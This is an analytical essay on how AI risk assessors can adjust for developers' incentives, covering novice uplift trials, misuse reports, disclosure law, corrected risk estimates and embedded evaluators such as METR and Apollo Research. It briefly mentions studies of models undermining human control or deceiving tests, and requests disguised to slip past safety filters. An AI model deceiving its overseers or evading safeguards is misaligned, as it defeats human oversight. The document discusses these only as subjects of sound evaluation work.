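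The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, which hints at a benefit, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among those who stayed for the full study, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But across five independent tasks, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about 12% of the time. People who drop out may also differ between the two groups, so this comparison is weaker than the main one.

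A second trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that AI models had a large effect on work that people do at a computer. Novices answered specialist questions and completed coding tasks, with or without the models. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The researchers describe those with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer. Its 95% interval was 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

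AI helped novices on quite different tests. They averaged 28% with AI and 5% without it on one set of practical virology questions, and 41% with AI and 10% without it on another set about human pathogens. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The trial didn't measure whether better answers would have led to success in a laboratory, and carrying out a procedure is much harder than answering a question about it.

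The two trials are consistent with each other. Suppose a project succeeds only if someone plans it correctly and then completes the laboratory work. If AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 5% to 17%, but the chance of completing the work stays at 6%, overall success rises from 0.3% to 1.0%. The success rate more than triples, but about 99% of attempts still fail. These percentages are illustrative, since neither trial measured the chance of making a weapon.

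Anthropic's own bioweapons experiment and the second trial both suggest that AI can help novices with knowledge and planning. In the laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, this help did not clearly improve the work novices completed. "Cannot rule out" was a fair description of that evidence, but "can help novices make a weapon" would have overstated it.

As of December 2026, the laboratory result is more than a year out of date. An assessor who uses it to judge current models may underestimate the risk, because they may explain mistakes better or guide people through more of the work than the models tested. Someone would have to repeat the trial with newer models to find out.

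### Misuse reports and outside counts

Companies' own reports on criminal misuse contain evidence that outsiders cannot collect. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a largely automated espionage campaign in which attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Investigators at the victim organisations would have seen stolen logins and unusual traffic, but probably could not have worked out how much of the work a model had done. Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions, follow the model's actions and see which accounts were working together. It could also see failed attempts that left nothing for a victim to report.

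A company cannot see what an attacker does with a competitor's model, or with one downloaded and run privately. It may also not know what an attacker does with its own model's answers. Criminals can hide their purpose by splitting a job between accounts. A misuse report therefore includes only the cases that the company noticed and chose to describe, and striking cases are more likely to appear than routine ones. Such reports are good evidence that a kind of attack is possible, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

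On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

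This fits AISI's finding that models do well against weak defences. It also suggests that attackers did not need the most capable restricted model, though the centre's statement does not show what they would have done with access to it. The move to open models is a particular problem for developers because their own records can then show misuse falling while attacks increase.

Let N be the number of AI-assisted attacks, c the share that pass through one company's service, and d the share of those that the company detects. It will then count

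N × c × d

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, 30% use the company's models, and the company detects 40% of those, or 120. If attacks double but the share using the company's models falls to 10%, the company will detect only 80 at the same detection rate. Its report would show a one-third decline in misuse, and all its numbers would be correct. Better detection can cause the opposite error by raising the count when attacks haven't increased.

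Breach reports cover attacks made with any AI model, but they also cover attacks made without AI. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many people think AI contributed, but the regulator's total does not show how many breaches involved it. A flaw in one widely used product, or a single break-in at a company that stores data for many others, could also cause a sudden rise in reports.

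If the October rate had continued all month, there would have been about 1,600 reports. AI would account for roughly seven in eight of them if it had caused the entire increase since the spring, but its share could be close to zero if something else had caused the increase. To narrow that range, investigators would have to link breaches to the tools used in them, and much of the evidence for that is in developers' account records or on the attackers' machines.

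## How assessors can correct for a company's incentives

Assessors often have to start from the company's own figures and correct them. This takes seven steps: identify which part of the risk a claim concerns, ask whether the company gains from overstating or understating it, ask whether anyone can check the claim and how much a false one would hurt the company, list what is missing, find a source with the opposite interest, adjust the estimate, and publish the adjustment.

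In a hypothetical example, a company sells a model that finds flaws in software. It reports a 0.6 chance that the model is capable enough to help an unskilled person break into a hospital's network, and a 0.05 chance that its safeguards fail to stop that person. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.03.

### Which way the company gains

The risk estimate of 0.03 is the product of a capability figure (0.6) and a safeguard failure figure (0.05). A company that wants to impress customers gains if the capability figure is too high, which inflates the estimate, and if the failure figure is too low, which deflates it.

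A company might prefer a low capability figure in a document for a regulator, so the assessor should note who each document was for and what the company wanted from those readers at the time.

Past errors do not justify lowering all capability claims by a standard amount, because some overstated capabilities and others understated them. OpenAI's headline FrontierMath score for o3 was well above what Epoch AI measured on the released model, while Anthropic's RE-Bench score for an older Claude model was well below METR's.

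### What a false claim would cost

Anyone with access to the hypothetical model could rerun the capability test. The safeguard figure is harder to check because it depends partly on the company's records of blocked requests. When a claim is hard to check, the assessor has to consider what the company would lose by deliberately misreporting it.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A company with a safe model always says it is safe, and a company with a dangerous one says the same with probability f. After hearing the claim, the assessor should put the chance of danger at

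0.2f / (0.2f + 0.8)

If lying has no consequences for the company and f is 1, the chance stays at 20% after the claim. If legal penalties cut f to 0.5, the chance falls to 11%, and if they cut it to 0.1, to about 2%.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Because the ban covers misleading statements, it may apply to a company that publishes a true result in a way that hides its other results. Its wording also covers statements that exaggerate the danger.

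The ban has wide gaps. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects honest mistakes and probably most forecasts. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the ban doesn't cover false claims about the risk of ordinary fraud. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. A company that saved $50 million by misdescribing a risk would be $49 million ahead after paying the maximum for one violation.

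Securities law can cost a company much more, because investors can sue over their losses. They generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main rule against misleading investors covers half-truths but not pure silence. A developer that publishes nothing about a failed test may therefore be safer in court than one that publishes a partial account.

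*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a case involving Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to tell regulators what had happened. In March 2025 a federal court used the regulatory record to show where the public account fell short, and let important parts of an investor lawsuit proceed.

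The court also let investors sue over the description of the cars as "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines the term, but not over "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that no safety driver was on board. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, conclude that "plain, nontechnical language" is safer in public statements.

An assessor can weight a developer's claims by how much the developer risks if they are false. A developer risks more by falsely saying that its model falls below a defined threshold in its safety framework than by falsely saying that it takes safety seriously. The threshold claim therefore deserves more weight, and the vague one deserves almost none, because a developer would almost certainly make it even if it were false.

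New York's RAISE Act will add another record when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pao and colleagues explain that developers will have to send the state confidential risk summaries, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements in these filings. Government assessors with access to the filings will be able to compare them with what the company tells the public. Other assessors will benefit only if the prospect of that comparison makes companies more careful in their public statements.

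### What is missing and who might supply it

In the invented case, the company does not say how long its testers spent attacking the safeguards, which version they attacked, or whether it chose the pass mark beforehand. Each gap could change the estimate, and the assessor should list them before deciding how much to correct it.

Such gaps are common in documents that appear complete. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examines the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Three-quarters of their cards had safety-specific fields, but the safety sections often gave only general warnings and left out the test methods and observed failures. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how thoroughly it was documented, so an assessor can't assume that a widely used model has a well-documented safety record.

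SB 53 helps assessors a little. Developers may redact the documents it requires, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the information itself. If a result is missing without explanation, how much assessors can infer from its absence depends on how likely the company is to have it, as in the disclosure models of the 1980s.

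Assessors can fill some of the gaps in a company's disclosures with evidence from people who gain from the opposite conclusion, such as rival developers, researchers who collect bounties for breaking safeguards, and customers deciding whether a model is good enough to renew a contract. These sources are biased too. If the company puts the chance of safeguard failure at 0.05 and a rival puts it at 0.35, the midpoint of 0.20 is the best guess only if the company has understated the risk by as much as the rival has overstated it.

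In the invented case, an independent laboratory repeats the capability test with the computing power that customers can buy, and the assessor lowers the 0.6 estimate to 0.4. Bounty hunters get past the safeguards more often than the company's testers did. But they report successes more readily than failures, so the assessor discounts their results somewhat and puts the chance that the safeguards fail at 0.15.

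### The corrected estimate

The corrected risk is

0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06

The company overstated capability but understated safeguard failure by a factor of three, so its overall figure of 0.03 was half the correct figure of 0.06. An assessor who suspected hype and corrected only the capability figure would have arrived at 0.02, which is even further from the correct figure than the company's own number.

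Other corrections would give other answers. The table shows the risk for each combination.

| Corrected chance that the model is capable | Safeguards fail: 0.05 | Safeguards fail: 0.075 | Safeguards fail: 0.10 | Safeguards fail: 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

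The company deflated the risk if the corrected capability figure multiplied by the corrected chance of safeguard failure is above 0.03, and inflated it if the product is below 0.03. If the right capability figure is 0.4, the company deflated the risk when the right chance of safeguard failure is above 0.075. If the right chance of safeguard failure is 0.15, it deflated the risk when the right capability figure is above 0.2. In general, the company's estimate is too low whenever the assessor has to raise the failure figure by a larger factor than they lower the capability figure.

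A single corrected number doesn't show how uncertain the corrections are. If the chance that the model is capable could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, and the chance of failure from 0.05 to 0.25, the risk lies between 0.015 and 0.125. The company's estimate of 0.03 is inside that range, so the assessor can say that deflation is likely but not certain.

Multiplying the two figures also assumes that they are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that most current risk models make this assumption although it is rarely justified. A model's abilities tend to rise together. In the invented case, a model good enough to help with a break-in may also be better at understanding disguised requests that slip past a filter. Suppose safeguards fail 25% of the time if the model is capable and about 8% if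 it is not. The average is still 15%, but the risk is now 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 instead of 0.06.

An assessor could model every such connection, but the number grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues note that five quantities can be paired in ten ways, and ten quantities in 45. Where data are poor, a simple estimate with a wide range may be more reliable than a complicated one. Jackson and colleagues also warn that an estimate covering only some of the ways harm could happen is effectively a lower bound. The invented 0.06 covers one kind of misuse, so it is a poor measure of the model's total risk.

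Someone deciding whether the model has crossed a danger threshold should pay most attention to the 0.125 end of the range, while someone choosing which safeguard to improve first may need only a rough central figure.

### Publishing the adjustment

If an assessor corrects company evidence without explaining how, readers cannot tell whether the correction was careful or prejudiced. The Umeå researchers made this complaint about the UN panel, which never stated how it had allowed for the source of its evidence.

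Assessors can examine the evidence behind a company's claims, as METR (2026) did in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In the report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR judged that the survey revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

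METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Readers can see which evidence METR rejected, why, and what it relied on instead. A reader who distrusted METR's tests would know that little else supported its verdict.

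For the invented company, the assessor would publish the reported and corrected figures for both claims, the evidence behind each correction and the full range. Brundage and colleagues add that an audited company should have a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and that findings should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. A new version of the model or its filters would be a good reason to withdraw the 0.06 figure.

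### Why many company reports may be no better than one

Assessors often gain confidence when several reports agree, but agreement is weak evidence if every author has the same reason to lean one way. Suppose n reports all miss the truth by an average of b, and otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of σ. The mean squared error of their average, a standard measure of how far an estimate tends to be from the truth, is

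b² + σ²/n

Averaging more reports reduces the error from random variation but not the error from a bias they share. Ten reports with a bias of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 have a mean squared error of 0.2² + 0.3²/10 = 0.049, while one unbiased test with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a mean squared error of 0.04. Averaging even a million of the biased reports would not bring their error below 0.04.

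The Safety Report cites four references, all from industry, for its statement that groups linked to nation-states use AI in their operations. If the companies behind them share a bias, the four references may give assessors little more evidence than one would.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions and being more confident when their results agree. This helps with errors in the models' structure, but not with errors in their inputs if all the models take them from the same system card.

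Company reports are still useful under this formula. In the example, an average that weights the ten reports at 45% and the unbiased test at 55% has an error of about 0.022, roughly half that of the test alone. If the assessor can remove three-quarters of the reports' bias, leaving 0.05, the error of the ten reports falls even lower, to about 0.012, without any outside test.

### How independent the outside evaluators are

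An outside test counts for so much in this calculation because it is supposed to be unbiased. Outside evaluators who work within AI companies can see far more than other outsiders, but they may depend on the company for money, access or permission to publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that the company cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some of that information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company lets evaluators see it and publish reasoned conclusions. OpenAI named four evaluators a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the main terms.

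| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | METR publishes its findings. Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More limited rights than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed areas | Apollo publishes reports and may explain the limits on its work. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
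| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Transluce publishes its findings, subject to the same powers of redaction and delay |

Some of this is a large improvement on testing a finished model from outside. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo staff will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether models undermine it when OpenAI's employees use them. An evaluator with access only to the public product could study neither question. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well the company's tests catch deception and other bad behaviour, which would help assessors decide how much to trust OpenAI's reassuring results.

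OpenAI has given evaluators less access than it promised, though. In September Sam Altman said they would have "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the agreements plausibly meet a separate pledge the industry made at the White House, but not Altman's. He still praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and notes that it admitted them voluntarily.

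A delayed report eventually arrives, but by then newer models may have surpassed the one it describes. Redaction creates a different problem, because the report may arrive on time without the evidence an assessor needs to judge it.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

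METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redactions had mattered to its conclusions apart from those it noted. Without such statements, a reader could not tell whether redactions had removed a few trade secrets or a report's main evidence.

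The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public account with a private one, which outsiders can almost never do. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

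In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed their early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was true according to the company's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. This is a small, well-documented example of disclosure deflating assessed risk.

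When a company redacts the evidence but not the conclusion, readers have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, and some critics do not. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, has only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and is socially close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

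METR's finances are less of a concern. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the assessment for eleven weeks. That is a small team for judging how a company of Anthropic's size does research, which supports Gyges's point about size.

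The results are some evidence of METR's independence. METR criticised Anthropic's survey, thought the company might have crossed a threshold, and reached a higher estimate than the company had given the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. However, fast progress impresses investors and fits Amodei's public warnings, so the finding did not clearly go against Anthropic's interests. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards had failed would be a harder test of the arrangement.

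Accenture, a consulting company, has a more obvious conflict of interest. It became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic pays for the evaluation and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither existed yet. It also said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

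*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which would show readers how far they can rely on an audit. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues described in January 2026 as the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

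METR's access to internal data and staff resembles level 2, but its November assessment covered only one question about one company. OpenAI's pilots are also narrower than a review of the whole organisation. Because neither company's evaluators can rule out deception, assessors should give b in the formula a small but nonzero value, treating the evaluators' reports as less biased than the company's own.

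Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. Several of the paper's co-authors worked for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, all of which now have such access, so they had an interest in promoting audits. But most of these rules would restrict auditors, which makes the recommendations more credible.

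### How medicine handles sponsored research

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because drug companies pay for many of the trials that determine whether their products sell. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

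If half of independent studies were favourable, about 64% of sponsored ones would be. Some of that difference may be genuine, since companies may test more promising products. But the usual checks on study quality did not explain the difference, because sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

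The review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results. An assessor can therefore take the scores and test conditions from a system card but draw their own conclusion. This would have helped with OpenAI's unexplained conclusion about o3's biology tests.

Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for AI, and it would be a mistake to apply the 1.27 itself. Drug companies usually have to register their trials and fix the main measure in advance, and AI developers mostly do not, so sponsorship might have a larger effect on AI tests. AI developers also have reasons to exaggerate dangerous capabilities, an incentive with no close parallel in drug trials.

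Medical researchers disagree about whether funding should count against a study on its own. In 2013 Lisa Bero argued that Cochrane's tool for rating bias should include it as a standard item. Jonathan Sterne replied that it should not, because funding causes bias through flaws in how researchers design, conduct and report studies, and raters should look for those flaws directly. The Cochrane result partly supports Bero, since the usual checks left a gap unexplained. But Sterne's argument is a reason to avoid double counting, so an assessor who has already corrected a score for weak elicitation should not also apply the full discount for sponsorship.

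Assessors can combine these judgements using GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and signs that researchers left results unpublished.

The laboratory trial of novices in mid-2025 shows how GRADE might work for AI. Because the trial was randomised, its evidence starts with a high certainty rating. Assessors would lower the rating by one level for imprecision, because the confidence interval is wide, and by another if the question is about the models of December 2026, because the trial tested much older ones. The trial is therefore low-certainty evidence about current models, even though the researchers did their work well and had no product to sell.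 Assessors can thus use GRADE to lower confidence in a reassuring result from an independent source as readily as in a company's claim.

### Whether corrections import the assessor's prejudice

To correct for a company's incentives, assessors have to judge its motives, and they may adjust every number toward what they already believed. They could lower every capability score if they are convinced that AI companies exaggerate, or raise every score if they are convinced that the companies hide dangers.

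The formula for shared bias shows when this is a serious problem. If the true bias is b and the assessor subtracts a guess, g, the remaining squared bias is

(b − g)²

Suppose a company's incentives bias its reported figures by b, and an assessor corrects them by subtracting g, an estimate of that bias. The squared bias changes from b² to (b − g)², which is smaller whenever g has the same sign as b and is less than twice its size. A correction can therefore be quite inaccurate and still help. Leaving the figures alone is no more neutral, since it assumes that b is zero.

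But correcting in the wrong direction makes the error larger. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 70% chance that a company's reports are 0.2 too high and a 30% chance that they are 0.2 too low. With no correction, the expected squared bias is 0.04. Subtracting the full 0.2 raises it to 0.048, even though the assessor is probably right about the direction. Subtracting 0.08 lowers it to about 0.034, the minimum. An assessor who is unsure about the direction should make only a small correction and publish a wide range.

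Assessors can also limit their own prejudice by choosing their correction rules before they see a company's results, and by having colleagues with different views of the industry make the corrections separately. Colleagues can also rate the evidence without being told which company produced it, though the details will often reveal the company. Jackson and colleagues note that expert judgement is prone to bias and usually needs a structured process with an experienced facilitator. These precautions don't remove prejudice, but if assessors publish each correction, readers who disagree with one can replace it. In the invented example, a reader who rejected the 0.15 and kept the company's 0.05 would get 0.02, and would know why their result differed from the assessor's.

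### Whether corrections discourage candour

Corrections can also lead companies to disclose less. Suppose two developers have safeguards that fail 15% of the time, but only one publishes its failure rate. If the assessor assigns the other developer the average published figure, say 5%, the one that published looks three times as risky, and other companies will notice that disclosure counted against it.

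The assessor can avoid this by treating silence as sceptically as the disclosure models recommend. If the assessor gave the silent developer an estimate of 20%, the candid developer would look better. A developer that had never run the test might look worse than it deserved, but it could fix that by running the test.

Assessors can also report risk separately from the quality of disclosure. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey in detail only because Anthropic had included it in a report and let outsiders review it. A reader who concluded that Anthropic was less careful than a rival with no survey would be penalising Anthropic for disclosing the survey. An assessor can prevent this by stating both that a company has disclosed a lot and that what it disclosed is worrying.

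Assessors cannot control some of the consequences companies face for being candid. Pao and colleagues warn companies that every transparency report and incident filing gives plaintiffs another record to compare with the company's public statements. Officials may also act on a company's admissions, as some observers believe happened with the export-control order against Anthropic. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith gives honest companies some protection. Governments could do more by requiring all large developers to publish the same kinds of results, so that no company stands out as the only one admitting a weakness.
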